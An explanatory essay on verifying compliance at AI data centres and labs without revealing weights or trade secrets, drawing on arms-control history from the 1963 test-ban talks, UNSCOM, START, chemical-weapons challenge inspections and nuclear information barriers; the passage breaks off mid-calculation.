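# Verifying compliance at sensitive AI facilities without disclosing protected information: human and automated inspection

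## What must an inspection of an AI facility establish, and what must stay secret?

In an inspection of an AI facility, outsiders check whether the work done there follows rules its owner has accepted. The facility is usually a data centre, where thousands of specialised chips train and run AI models, or the laboratory whose staff design those models. The rules might come from a treaty between rival states, a national law or an audit contract. One rule might require a developer, before widely releasing any large model, to test its ability to help people make weapons of mass destruction. Another might cap the computation used in a single training run.

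The files that would show compliance are largely the same ones that contain the owner's most valuable secrets. To learn how a company trained a model, an inspector would want to see the training code, the data and the model itself. The company would be especially reluctant to show these to an inspector who works for a rival state.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) found only a handful of papers from 2023 to 2025 on verifying rules for the most advanced AI. Demand for this research has since grown faster than the research itself. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asks only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI systems doing the research that produces their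 successors. An early version had 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive, and the programmer Simon Willison soon recorded 1,324.

The signatories reasoned that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the same pressure. The letter does not mention inspections, but a slowdown that nobody can check would do little to relieve that pressure, since each party would still have to assume that the others were cheating. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) judged that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after a few years of serious effort. The signatories think the automation of AI research may be close, so there may not be enough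 time for that work.

### The parties, the declaration and the questions

The literature borrows the terms "Prover" and "Verifier" from computer security. The Prover is the state or company whose facility is being inspected and which wants to show that it complies. The Verifier is the state, agency or auditor that checks. In a treaty, the Prover is normally a government, which answers for the companies on its territory. The Verifier can be an international body, as the International Atomic Energy Agency is for nuclear material, or the other side, as when the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other. In a mutual agreement, each state is both Prover and Verifier. Harack and colleagues assume that the Prover wants to demonstrate its compliance but would also cheat wherever it expected to get away with it, which seems the right assumption for rivals.

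Inspection starts from a declaration, the Prover's own statement of which chips it has and which workloads it has run on them. A workload is any job run on AI chips, such as training a model or answering users' requests. Even with a good deal of data on how the hardware is behaving, it is very hard to tell what kind of workload is running, and harder still if someone tries to disguise it. A declaration gives the Verifier a specific claim to check, so it doesn't have to work out what the chips are doing from observation alone.

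Baker and colleagues break the job of checking a declaration into parts, which come down to four questions:

- Are all the Prover's AI chips on the declared list, in the declared numbers and places?
- Did the declared workloads really run as the Prover described them?
- Did the declared chips run anything else?
- Do the declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require? Did a model, for instance, pass a required safety test?

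If all the answers are satisfactory, they establish compliance by ruling out every place a large violation could have happened. The scheme is therefore only as strong as its weakest part, because a Prover that intends to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught. If an inspection would catch 95 per cent of false training records but only 20 per cent of hidden data centres, the Prover will hide a data centre and face a 20 per cent chance of being caught. Baker and colleagues aim to catch uses of thousands of high-end chips over several months, and accept that smaller uses may go undetected.

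Some of these questions are harder than others, because a Prover can show that something exists by producing it but needs a great deal of evidence, of many kinds, to show that something does not exist. The question about undeclared work can still be answered because chips are countable and their capacity is finite. If a site holds 100,000 chips and the Verifier can account for 98 per cent of their capacity, the unexplained remainder equals 2,000 chips running full time, which is already around the scale that Baker and colleagues want to detect. Visits to declared buildings cannot rule out undeclared sites, so for those the Verifier has to rely on intelligence work and on tracking the supply of chips.

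Passing the safety test means little unless the model that passed is the model in use, so the Verifier must first verify the workloads. Testing the Prover's public products from outside is not enough, partly because many worrying uses, such as a large cyber attack operation, are never public. A dishonest Prover might also recognise the test questions and serve special answers, and outside testing shows nothing about how a model was developed. Even a perfect inspection would not establish whether the test measures the danger that worried the negotiators.

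### Protected information and who loses by its disclosure

Protected information is whatever the Prover may lawfully keep from the Verifier. The best-known example is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. RAND, an American policy research institute, called them the "crown jewels" of a developer's work in its 2024 report on securing them, because anyone who copies them benefits from all the data, computation and research behind them and can run the model for their own purposes. The developer loses its investment, and outsiders may also be harmed because the thief does not have to keep the developer's restrictions on misuse.

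Training methods are harder to guard because they are spread through code, documents, messages and people's heads. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers these methods, meaning the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. It reports that, for language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months as methods improved. At that rate, a rival two years behind who obtained the missing methods would need an eighth of the computation for the same result. The company would lose its lead, its home state may lose a strategic advantage, and some methods could give more people access to dangerous capabilities.

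Customer data belongs to people who never agreed to an inspection. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) lists recent leaks: shared conversations with the chatbots ChatGPT and Grok that became publicly searchable, and transcripts that data brokers reportedly sold, including patient information that healthcare workers had typed in. None of these leaks came from an inspection, but they show what can be in the records that a Verifier would want to sample from a system that answers users' requests.

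Inspections may also need to protect state secrets, because armies and intelligence agencies use AI too and a treaty might cover their chips. Baker and colleagues regard a list of chips and sites as much less sensitive than a record of what the chips did, because a competitor gains little from the list. They note that the superpowers told each other where their nuclear bases were. Harack and colleagues, however, point out that a military that depends on its chips will not want an adversary to know where they all are, and they therefore advise states not to build AI facilities next to sensitive military equipment. Both can be right, since commercial data centres are hard to hide anyway, while military ones may be worth hiding.

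### Transparency against security

The more a Prover reveals, the more certain the Verifier can be, but the more exposed the Prover becomes. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, and it has often arisen in arms control. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors in Iraq partly because he feared they would learn how his security apparatus worked and foreign powers would use that knowledge to attack his regime. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, in part because effective checks would have required collecting information, possibly including trade secrets, from the civilian biotechnology industry. The great powers also doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them, so they had less reason to accept such disclosure. With AI, by contrast, states may well see cheating as a grave danger and demand strong proof of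 compliance where secrets are most valuable.

The tradeoff is less severe when the Verifier's spies already know what an inspection would reveal. It would disappear if a method could demonstrate compliance and reveal nothing else, and much of the technical work in this field is an attempt to get close to that.

An inspection can give away information through agreed disclosure, inadvertent disclosure or spying. Suppose an inspector counts the chips in a data hall and reports the number, as both sides agreed. That is agreed disclosure, even though a rival can use the count to estimate the largest model the site could train. The inspector also notices how the machines are cabled together, and an expert could infer from this how the company divides up its training runs. That is inadvertent disclosure, because the information reached the Verifier as a by-product of an agreed check and nobody set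 out to take it. Hiding a recorder behind a cabinet would be spying.

The parties can negotiate agreed disclosures beforehand, and searches and penalties can deter a spy. Deterrence cannot prevent inadvertent disclosure, because even an honest inspector cannot unsee the cables. The only way to prevent it is to keep the information from reaching the inspector. A host also cannot tell an observant inspector from an intelligence officer working as one, so it will presumably take precautions against intelligence officers.

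### The arithmetic of leakage

One way to keep information in is to limit how much can come out, and the limit is easy to calculate. Take a model with one trillion weights, each stored in 8 bits:

1,000,000,000,000 × 8 bits = 8 trillion bits, or one terabyte.

Now suppose that the only thing leaving the facility is a daily verdict, "compliant" or "not compliant". That is one bit a day:

365 × 10 = 3,650 bits in ten years, or some 460 bytes.

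At that rate, copying the weights out would take about 22 billion years, however clever the thief. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. For the model above, that would be one per cent of the weights. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, already limits outbound traffic from its own systems so that the size of the weights makes them harder to steal. Baker and colleagues apply the same idea to inspection. A Prover can let a Verifier run secret tests on its model with less worry if the only output is "pass" or "fail".

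The calculation assumes that only the verdict leaves the facility. Other information could also leave in an inspector's memory or through a radio hidden in the test equipment.

The calculation is very different for ideas. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. RAND observes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass on some of these secrets. Suppose a training method fills one page, about 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits uncompressed. Compression software built on language models can shrink familiar kinds of text to about a tenth of its size, which would be 2,400 bits. If someone had rigged the checking system to encode a message in its verdicts, ten years of verdicts could carry the whole page with capacity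 left over.

Honest verdicts convey much less information. If 99 in 100 are "compliant" and everyone expects that, each conveys about 0.08 bits on average, which adds up to roughly 300 bits over the decade. But a Verifier who already knows the field may need only a few bits to learn a secret. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one object among a million, provided each question halves the remaining possibilities. If a rival laboratory has already narrowed a competitor's method down to sixteen candidates, four such answers are enough to identify it.

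How far this works in practice is unclear. Rinberg and colleagues had a small AI model put ten yes-or-no questions to a larger one about problems that the small model had got wrong and the larger one could solve. With the ten answers, one bit each, the small model corrected 23 to 72 per cent of its failures on easier sets of problems and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones. In a control, it answered its own questions and still corrected 19 to 67 per cent on the easier sets and 6.5 to 36 per cent on the harder ones, so most of the gain came from working through the problems again. When the larger model wrote the questions as well, the share corrected on a set of programming tasks rose from 38 to 52 per cent, though the questions themselves may then have contained hints. The experiment covered school mathematics, science and code, not attempts to extract trade secrets. Still, it fits the suspicion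 that a few bits are most useful to a questioner who already knows what to ask, and a Verifier state with its own advanced AI industry would have many such people.

A cap on the amount of output therefore protects weights extremely well but ideas rather badly. To protect ideas, the parties must also agree on which questions the Verifier may ask, and on who or what may examine the records to answer them.

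People, fixed software or an AI system could carry out the inspection. People can investigate unexpected findings, but they remember what they have seen. Fixed software runs only the tests that both sides approved in advance, and will miss any violation its designers did not anticipate. An AI system could choose further checks as a person would, while running inside a sealed machine that releases only the agreed result. Baker and colleagues expect human inspectors to pose the greatest problem for confidentiality. Arms control has long dealt with that problem through managed access, rules that let the host limit what inspectors see.

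## How do human inspectors learn too much, and how have treaties limited it?

Programmers can write code that keeps and sends only what its task requires, but, as Harack pointed out in *AI Verification* (2026), no one can guarantee the same of a human inspector. A host therefore has two ways to protect itself, both of which treaties have used: controlling what inspectors see, and trying to control what they do with that information afterwards.

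### What inspectors notice, remember and work out

An inspector who enters a military base to count missiles also sees the guards, the fences and the state of the roads, which could help someone plan an attack. Harack and colleagues describe this as a key concern in Cold War negotiations.

Hosts usually limit what inspectors learn by hiding sensitive items before the team comes in. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows any member state that suspects another of cheating to demand a "challenge inspection". According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the host can clear papers out of offices, cover equipment and log off the computers.

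The convention also imposes duties of secrecy on inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, for what they do see. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* bars them from recording anything they learn incidentally that has no bearing on compliance, and limits access to confidential information within the organisation to those who need it. Each inspector signs a secrecy agreement that covers their employment and the five years after it. Anyone who breaks the rules faces disciplinary measures and, in a serious case, can lose immunity from prosecution. Losing immunity is some deterrent because inspectors otherwise have the privileges of diplomats, as India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention notes.

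These duties should deter gossip and the sale of documents, but they can do much less to stop inspectors from using their knowledge in a later job. According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), inspectors can normally serve for no more than seven years, so people who have spent years inspecting other countries' chemical plants regularly leave the organisation. A former inspector could steer a new employer away from a process that failed elsewhere without leaving any evidence.

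The general duty of silence has no end date, but the personal agreement behind it does. Whether five years is long enough depends on the secret. Five years would outlast the commercial value of most AI training methods if those methods keep improving as fast as RAND found, but a weapon design can stay sensitive for decades.

Experts can also infer a great deal from little evidence. A chemist with a full analysis of one sample from a factory drain might learn what the factory makes, and perhaps how. The host can therefore insist that the analysis show only whether the sample contains chemicals on the treaty's lists or their breakdown products. This works when the parties can define a narrow question in advance, but it helps less with things inspectors have to see for themselves. The problem may grow with time. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that better AI analysis will help a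 Verifier detect violations and also infer things it was never meant to learn. A photograph that revealed nothing sensitive when the parties agreed to it could reveal more when a better model analyses it ten years later. The OPCW's rules allow inspectors to leave photographs and plans locked up at the inspected site, which would help here because nobody outside could run new software on them.

Follow-up questions are harder to restrict, because a good inspector is supposed to ask them. An inspector who sees an unexplained pipe will ask about it, and then about what flows through it. OPCW inspectors may request only what their mandate requires and should begin with the least intrusive procedure they find acceptable, but what the mandate requires can depend on the last answer. It is hard to say how much information has leaked this way. The two best-known disputes over inspectors, about nuclear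 tests in 1963 and Iraq in the 1990s, concerned spying rather than follow-up questions.

### The test-ban dispute of 1963

In the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests. Distant instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so Washington wanted to send inspectors to the site of suspicious tremors. Moscow said that the inspectors would be spies. Much of the argument was about how many visits a year each country would have to accept. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* and Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) give these figures:

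| Date | United States wanted | Soviet Union would accept |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | 0 |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

Part of the gap in late 1962 came from a misunderstanding. Soviet officials believed that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had offered two to four inspections, while Dean maintained that he had said eight to ten. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the conversations took place without an interpreter.

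The figures of three and seven visits were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could tolerate. Daley points out that neither came from a seismologist. The difference between them makes little sense as a measure of the danger from spies, because if escorts can prevent spying, four more visits add little risk, and if they can't, even three are too many.

Kennedy thought precautions could work. He offered to accept any reasonable measure against spying on the way to a site, as long as inspectors could confirm they had reached the right place and were free to examine a limited area there. Khrushchev came to the opposite view, and on 15 July 1963 he told Kennedy's envoy, Averell Harriman, that he would not accept even one inspection. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev compared the American assurances to a cat's promise to eat only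 the mice and leave the bacon alone. When Harriman replied that the cat would not get the bacon if Khrushchev kept someone in the room, Khrushchev said the cat would take it as soon as the man turned his head.

Harriman was in effect proposing an escort, and Khrushchev's answer is a fair objection to escorts in general. Escorts can keep a team on an agreed route, but they can't control what inspectors look at along the way, and over several days the escorts' attention will lapse.

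Fear of spying may not fully explain the refusal, however. At the same meeting Khrushchev offered to admit Western inspectors to posts at railway junctions, airfields and ports to guard against surprise attack, in return for Soviet posts in the West. The difference may be that those posts would have been in agreed zones, whereas inspections of tremors could have taken place anywhere in the country. Kennedy had conceded that a suspicious tremor might occur at a highly sensitive defence installation, and answered only that "some arrangement can be worked out".

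The treaty the three countries signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where verification didn't require inspectors on the ground. Underground testing continued. Khrushchev had said he would still accept "black boxes", unmanned seismic stations on Soviet soil, so he objected more to visiting inspectors than to monitoring itself.

### Espionage under cover of the Iraq inspections

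The inspections of Iraq in the 1990s made Khrushchev's suspicion look less far-fetched. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN sent a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to find and dismantle Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The Arms Control Association noted that UNSCOM relied on arms and intelligence experts who were lent and paid by member states.

Some of the leaked information came from work UNSCOM's leaders knew about. Iraqi units coordinated the hiding of weapons over low-powered radios, and an operation called Shake the Tree listened in with commercial scanners, as Gellman reported in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N* (1999). The people who organised the hiding belonged to Saddam Hussein's inner circle, so Washington also learned about the regime's own security from the intercepts. One American official called this "a kind of windfall", and CBS News reported that the administration had always acknowledged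 learning valuable things as a by-product. According to press reports that the Arms Control Association summarised in early 1999, the information also helped Washington choose targets for its air strikes of December 1998. An American official denied that intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM had served any effort to change the regime.

Gellman also described an operation that UNSCOM had not authorised. The commission remotely monitored more than 300 Iraqi sites, and for the first three years its inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, it began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations, which American technicians built and maintained. According to Gellman's sources, the technicians were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas in the relays to pick up microwave links between Iraqi commanders and their troops.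 The intercepts were useful to American military planners but not to UNSCOM. The commission's director of operations, a US Air Force colonel, clashed repeatedly with the chief engineer, who would tell UNSCOM little about the work. Washington eventually recalled the colonel. The sources also said that the CIA had told the commission's American deputy chairman about the operation, but that the US government kept it from the Swedish chairman, Rolf Ekeus.

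Gellman relied on documents and unnamed officials. Ekeus found the story hard to believe because, he said, the relays stood in the open and Iraqi counterintelligence constantly took them apart. Yet Ekeus later accused the United States and other powers of exploiting the inspection teams, including to track Saddam Hussein's movements, according to The Irish Times' *America 'exploited' UN Iraq arms inspectors*. The claim that countries exploited the inspections is therefore well supported, and the claim about hidden antennas somewhat less so. If the antennas were there, Iraqi technicians handled the equipment and missed them, which is discouraging for any plan that relies on the host to examine what inspectors bring.

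The US government could also learn a good deal without hidden antennas. In 1991, American team leaders reported directly to it until Ekeus stopped this. A senior official later insisted that the Americans on the teams had worked only for UNSCOM while they were there, but added that "afterwards, of course", their government debriefed them. It did not need to bribe or recruit them because they already worked for it. Shrouds and escorts could not have prevented these debriefings, which took place after the inspectors had gone home.

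### Why the inspector's employer matters

The reforms that followed focused on who paid the inspectors. In March 1999, a UN panel recommended that monitoring in Iraq be, if anything, more intrusive, but with UN employees instead of experts on loan wherever possible (Springer, *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*). The UN Security Council's *UN Resolution 1284* then provided for a successor to UNSCOM staffed by international civil servants, whom Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government. Governments could pass intelligence to the new commission but could expect none in return.

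Most arms control agreements do not separate the inspector from the government that wants the information in this way. In *Who Watches?*, a short study from a research sprint at Uppsala University, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) sorted 99 verification mechanisms from 31 agreements by who carries them out. In agreements between two states, the parties' own inspectors ran 58 of 61 mechanisms. In agreements among several states, the parties ran 53 per cent, bodies set up by the treaty ran 26 per cent, and outside bodies ran the rest. Both kinds of body together ran only 21 per cent of mechanisms across all the agreements, but they ran nine of the 13 mechanisms for challenging a suspected violation.

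These figures count provisions in agreements, not inspections carried out, and 13 is a small number. Still, they fit what the parties would likely want. A state that fears cheating trusts its own inspectors most, and two rivals can each send their own in exchange for admitting the other's. In a treaty with many members, when one accuses another, a finding by the accuser's inspectors would convince few of the rest.

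How much an inspection discloses depends largely on who employs the inspector. An inspector who works for a rival government will report everything of interest to it, and may do so legitimately, so the host can protect information only by keeping it out of sight. An international inspector is supposed to pass on only the facts that bear on compliance, so what the inspector notices by accident need not reach the rival. However, the accusing state then has to rely on someone else's summary. UNSCOM also showed that staff on loan from governments can break this restriction without the knowledge of the chairman or the host.

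Rivals also don't readily agree on who is neutral. During the test-ban talks, the Soviet Union rejected a single administrator for the worldwide detection system and asked for a three-man body instead. Khrushchev complained that the American proposals would subject his defence programme "to the will of a third party".

### START: two rivals with their own inspectors

The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and the Soviet Union. Each country declared the number, types and locations of the weapons the treaty covered. Each checked the other's declaration using satellites, radar that tracked missile test flights, and visits where inspectors mostly made simple measurements (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*).

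The rules for checking were much more complicated. Harack and colleagues put the verification protocol at 500 pages. Each side received the other's list of inspectors in advance and could object to people on it, and escorts stayed with the inspectors on site. Inspectors could look inside a building or container only if it was large enough to hold an item the treaty limited. When they counted the warheads on a missile, the host could cover them, so inspectors saw how many there were but not what they looked like.

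These methods suited missile treaties because missiles are hard to hide, and counting them under covers is enough to check a limit on their number. The two countries had also practised inspections on intermediate-range missiles, under a 1987 treaty, before extending them to the long-range missiles that mattered more to them. Baker found no known major failure in the verification of either treaty, or of START's successor, New START. That finding concerns undetected violations. It doesn't cover what else the inspectors learned, which neither government had any reason to publish.

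### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The chemical negotiators had a harder problem. Almost any chemical plant might hide banned production, and most plants belong to companies with trade secrets of their own. An inspector can't settle the matter with a tape measure, and the host may have good reasons to keep the inspector out of some rooms. The convention deals with this by having the two sides negotiate access on the spot, against a clock. As the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site sets it out, a challenge inspection runs roughly as follows:

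1. A member state names a site and explains its suspicion. The head of the OPCW picks a team as small as the job allows, with no nationals of the accusing or the accused state. The accused state, which is the host, gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country.
2. The host and the team settle the boundary of the site. A host that rejects the boundary in the request can propose another, which has to take in all of the original. If they still disagree 72 hours after the team gets there, the host's boundary stands.
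3. The team watches the exits. It logs and photographs the vehicles that leave and may inspect them, but it may not search people or their private cars.
4. The host briefs the team, hands over a map and points out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and irrelevant. The team then draws up a plan of where it wants to go and gives the host a copy.
5. They negotiate access place by place. The host has to let the team inside the boundary within 108 hours of its arrival in the country. It may clear, shroud and log off as described earlier, restrict what the analysis of samples can report and, in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to a particular area.
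6. Where the host holds something back, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the thing has nothing to do with the suspected violation. It might lift part of a shroud, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.
7. The inspection ends after 84 hours unless the host agrees to more. The report may contain only information directly related to the convention, and the host can ask the OPCW not to circulate confidential details. The report also has to assess how much access and cooperation the host gave.

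The host may also ask for random selective access, in which the inspectors choose a set number of buildings and leave the others shut. Suppose a site has 50 buildings, two of which contain banned work, and the inspectors enter ten at random. The chance that they pick at least one of the two is:

1 − (40 × 39) ÷ (50 × 49) = 36 per cent.

If they enter 25, the chance of detection rises to 76 per cent, and the host still keeps half its buildings private. This assumes that nobody can move anything once the inspectors have chosen and that the inspectors recognise the banned work when they see it. Inspectors with a good tip can do better by using it to choose buildings instead of choosing at random.

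Although the team can't include interested nationals, the accusing state may send an observer. The observer can go wherever the host allows and has the right to stay in contact with the accusing state's embassy throughout, and the team must keep the observer informed of its findings. So even if the host keeps the observer out of a sensitive room, it can't stop what the team finds there from reaching the accusing state the same day.

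### What the rules cost the Verifier

A host that is violating the treaty can use all of these protections to hide evidence. The host of an undeclared site gets 12 hours' notice and can delay access for another 108, so it can have five days to remove evidence. That may not be enough time to remove every trace of nerve agent from a plant, and inspectors can take air and soil samples at the boundary while they wait, but it would be ample time to delete files. The rule against searching people as they leave is tolerable for chemical weapons because nobody can carry out a production line under their clothes, but a person could carry out a one-terabyte AI model on a drive in their pocket.

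The delay can be longer if a state has not designated an official point of entry, because most of the deadlines run from the team's arrival at one. The OPCW reported that 51 of its 193 member states had yet to designate one as of May 2025. Nobody knows how well the procedure would work against a determined violator, because no state has requested a challenge inspection since the convention came into force. The OPCW trains for challenge inspections every year, and it has investigated the use of toxic chemicals in Syria and elsewhere under other arrangements.

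The hardest part is deciding why a host has refused access. The convention forbids a host to invoke national security to hide a violation, but an inspector looking at a shroud can't tell whether that is happening. Gellman concluded that the Iraqis were hiding weapons programmes and the Americans were using the inspections to spy, as each side had accused the other of doing. A host in that position has reason to refuse the same access both to prevent spying and to hide a violation.

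Some invented numbers make the difficulty clearer. Suppose that one host in 20 is cheating in the building in question, that every cheat refuses entry, and that 30 per cent of honest hosts refuse as well, because they have legitimate secrets there. The probability that a host who refuses is cheating is then:

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3) = 15 per cent.

The refusal triples the probability that the host is cheating, but only to 15 per cent, so 85 per cent of hosts who refuse are innocent. Inspectors who treat every refusal as proof of guilt will therefore mostly accuse honest states, but if they accept every excuse, they will miss the violators who refuse access.

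The duty to offer other evidence makes the position bearable. Suppose that 90 per cent of honest hosts who refuse entry can satisfy the inspectors in some other way, but only 20 per cent of cheating hosts can. A host who refuses entry and then fails to satisfy the inspectors has a 58 per cent probability of cheating. For a host who succeeds, the probability is below 4 per cent, slightly lower than before the refusal. Managed access therefore depends on whether an honest host has something convincing to show in place of the secret, and a brief look through a doorway will often not be enough.

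## How have instruments checked secret weapons without showing them to inspectors?

An instrument can sometimes supply the substitute evidence that managed access needs. It measures the sensitive object, and the inspector sees only part of the result, or only a verdict. Inspectors have relied on instruments at missile factories, nuclear plants and chemical sites for decades. Nuclear warheads have proved much harder to check, and the ideas most useful for AI come from attempts to check them.

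### X-rays at a missile factory

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned a class of American and Soviet missiles that included the Soviet SS-20, but not the longer-range SS-25. The two missiles looked much alike in their canisters, and according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, they had the same first stage. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had made SS-20s and was still making SS-25s. The treaty therefore let up to 30 American inspectors live outside the factory and check what left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah.

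At missile bases, inspectors could use neutron detectors to tell SS-20 missiles from SS-25s. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 only one, so the pattern of neutrons coming out of the canister was different. This method did not work at the gate of the Votkinsk factory because missiles left before their warheads were fitted (Lifflander, 2015), so the Americans brought a huge X-ray machine called CargoScan.

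CargoScan showed its operators an X-ray picture, so what they could learn depended on the rules for using the scanner. Those rules took a long time to settle. According to an official history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet engineers had to finish the scanner's buildings, and Soviet officials had to approve the technical documents, equipment and procedures. In June 1989 the Los Angeles Times reported that complex monitoring instruments were causing delays. The following February, Soviet officials were still objecting to the operating procedures, the X-ray safety rules and the storage of data on magnetic tape. Tape would worry any host, because missile experts in Washington could study a recording long after an inspector's memory of the picture had faded.

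On 1 March 1990 a railcar carrying a missile came out of the gate of the Votkinsk plant, but the Soviet side would not accept that the scanner, CargoScan, was ready. According to the history on the Federation of American Scientists site, the car sat in a building in the American compound, under constant observation, until 9 March, when the plant announced that the car would leave unscanned. The American commander then invoked a treaty right to have the canister opened, and the Soviets opened it. Two more missiles left that day after only a manual inspection. The US secretary of state protested, experts from both sides spent five days at Votkinsk reviewing the procedures, and by the end of the month CargoScan was running under modified rules.

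In a dispute over an X-ray machine, the host let foreign inspectors look directly into a missile canister. An instrument that limits what inspectors see is little help to the host unless both sides agree how to use it before the first sensitive object arrives.

### Cameras and seals in nuclear plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states have not diverted uranium and plutonium from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Much of this work is confirming that nothing has happened. Refuelling a reactor can take weeks, so the IAEA records it with cameras and radiation detectors instead of keeping an inspector there throughout. The agency either receives the data in real time or has inspectors review them on site. After measuring a container's contents, inspectors can seal it. If the seal is intact on their next visit, they don't have to measure everything again.

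In 2025 the IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, so the equipment has not replaced inspectors. In 2023, by its own figures, the agency monitored 165 facilities remotely, about 12 per cent of the 1,367 facilities and other locations it lists.

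For the host, a camera has some advantages over an inspector, because it points only where the parties agreed and can't overhear conversations or ask questions. However, it keeps a record of everything in the frame, so it carries the same long-term risk as an inspector's photographs. To save inspectors' time, the IAEA is already automating the review of its images. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that the agency had authorised deep-learning image analysis at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. The same software could in principle also reduce disclosure if it passed on only the images that showed something undeclared and deleted the rest.

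The same report gives an availability above 99.9 per cent for cameras, electronic seals and other unattended systems, and says they kept track of nuclear material in Ukraine where the war limited inspectors' access. But the agency calculates that figure from system failures per use, so it does not measure whether the host cooperates. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond Access* (2026) says the real test comes when inspectors cannot reach a site or the equipment stops transmitting.

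That test came in Iran, where the IAEA (2026) told its board in June that it had stopped all field verification in February. CNN's *Cameras disabled, inspectors blocked* (2026) reported in September that the agency wanted Iran held to account for not complying with its safeguards. When a camera goes dark, the agency at least knows that something is wrong, but not what happened afterwards. If inspectors return, they can weigh and measure the uranium they find and compare it with the last reliable inventory. This would be slow but possible, because the uranium still exists somewhere.

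### Chemical analysis limited to an agreed list

Cameras reduce the number of people on site, but they still produce pictures that someone can look at. Chemical inspectors have a tool that withholds most of what it measures. It runs on a laptop connected to a gas chromatograph and mass spectrometer, which together identify the ingredients of a mixture.

An inspector dissolves the sample in a solvent and injects it into a chromatograph, which separates the mixture so that different compounds emerge at different times. A mass spectrometer then breaks the molecules into fragments and records how heavy they are, which gives each compound a recognisable pattern. Some compounds emerge together, so their patterns overlap. A program called AMDIS, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed with the chemical treaty in mind, separates the overlapping patterns and looks for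 each one in a database.

The choice of database determines what the inspector learns. Normally an analyst could search large commercial libraries and identify much of what the plant handles. OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis LAB* describes a "restricted" mode in which the analyst can search only the organisation's own database of chemicals relevant to the convention. Inspectors also call this working "blinded". If a drain at a pharmaceutical plant contains 60 compounds, including the ingredients of an unreleased drug, and none is in that database, the inspector learns little more than that there was no match.

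This is close to what inspectors of AI facilities would want, but any check against a list has two weaknesses. First, it cannot find anything that isn't on the list. The convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, but its schedules of specific chemicals did not include the Novichok nerve agents until member states voted to add them in 2019, the year after the attack on Sergei Skripal in England. Second, whoever controls the list decides what the check looks for. A Verifier that could secretly add a competitor's ingredients to the database could learn whether each one was present, so the host needs to know and accept everything on the list.

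The "blinding" is also limited, because the spectrometer still measures the whole sample and the software only withholds part of the result. The host has to trust that the program does this correctly and that nobody leaves with the raw data on the laptop.

### Information barriers for warheads

Raw data from warheads are far more dangerous. Plutonium emits gamma rays at energies that reveal its isotopes (variants of an element that differ in weight), and it emits neutrons at a rate that depends on its mass. Detailed measurements could help an expert reconstruct the warhead's design. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids nuclear-armed states from helping other countries build such weapons, so carelessly disclosing such data to an international inspector could violate the treaty.

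An information barrier is meant to let inspectors check a warhead without seeing secret measurements. Detectors and a computer sit inside a closed box next to the warhead's container. The computer analyses the measurements, and the inspector sees only a green or a red light.

In an attribute check, the computer tests whether the object has some agreed property, such as more than a certain mass of plutonium. Neither kind of radiation is enough for this by itself. Gamma rays from deep inside a lump of plutonium mostly don't escape, so they reveal the mix of isotopes but not the total amount. Neutrons do escape, but most of them come from one isotope, plutonium-240, which is only a small part of weapons-grade material. The computer therefore combines the two. If the neutrons indicate 0.15 kilograms of plutonium-240, and the gamma rays show 0.06 kilograms of plutonium-240 for every kilogram of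 plutonium-239, then:

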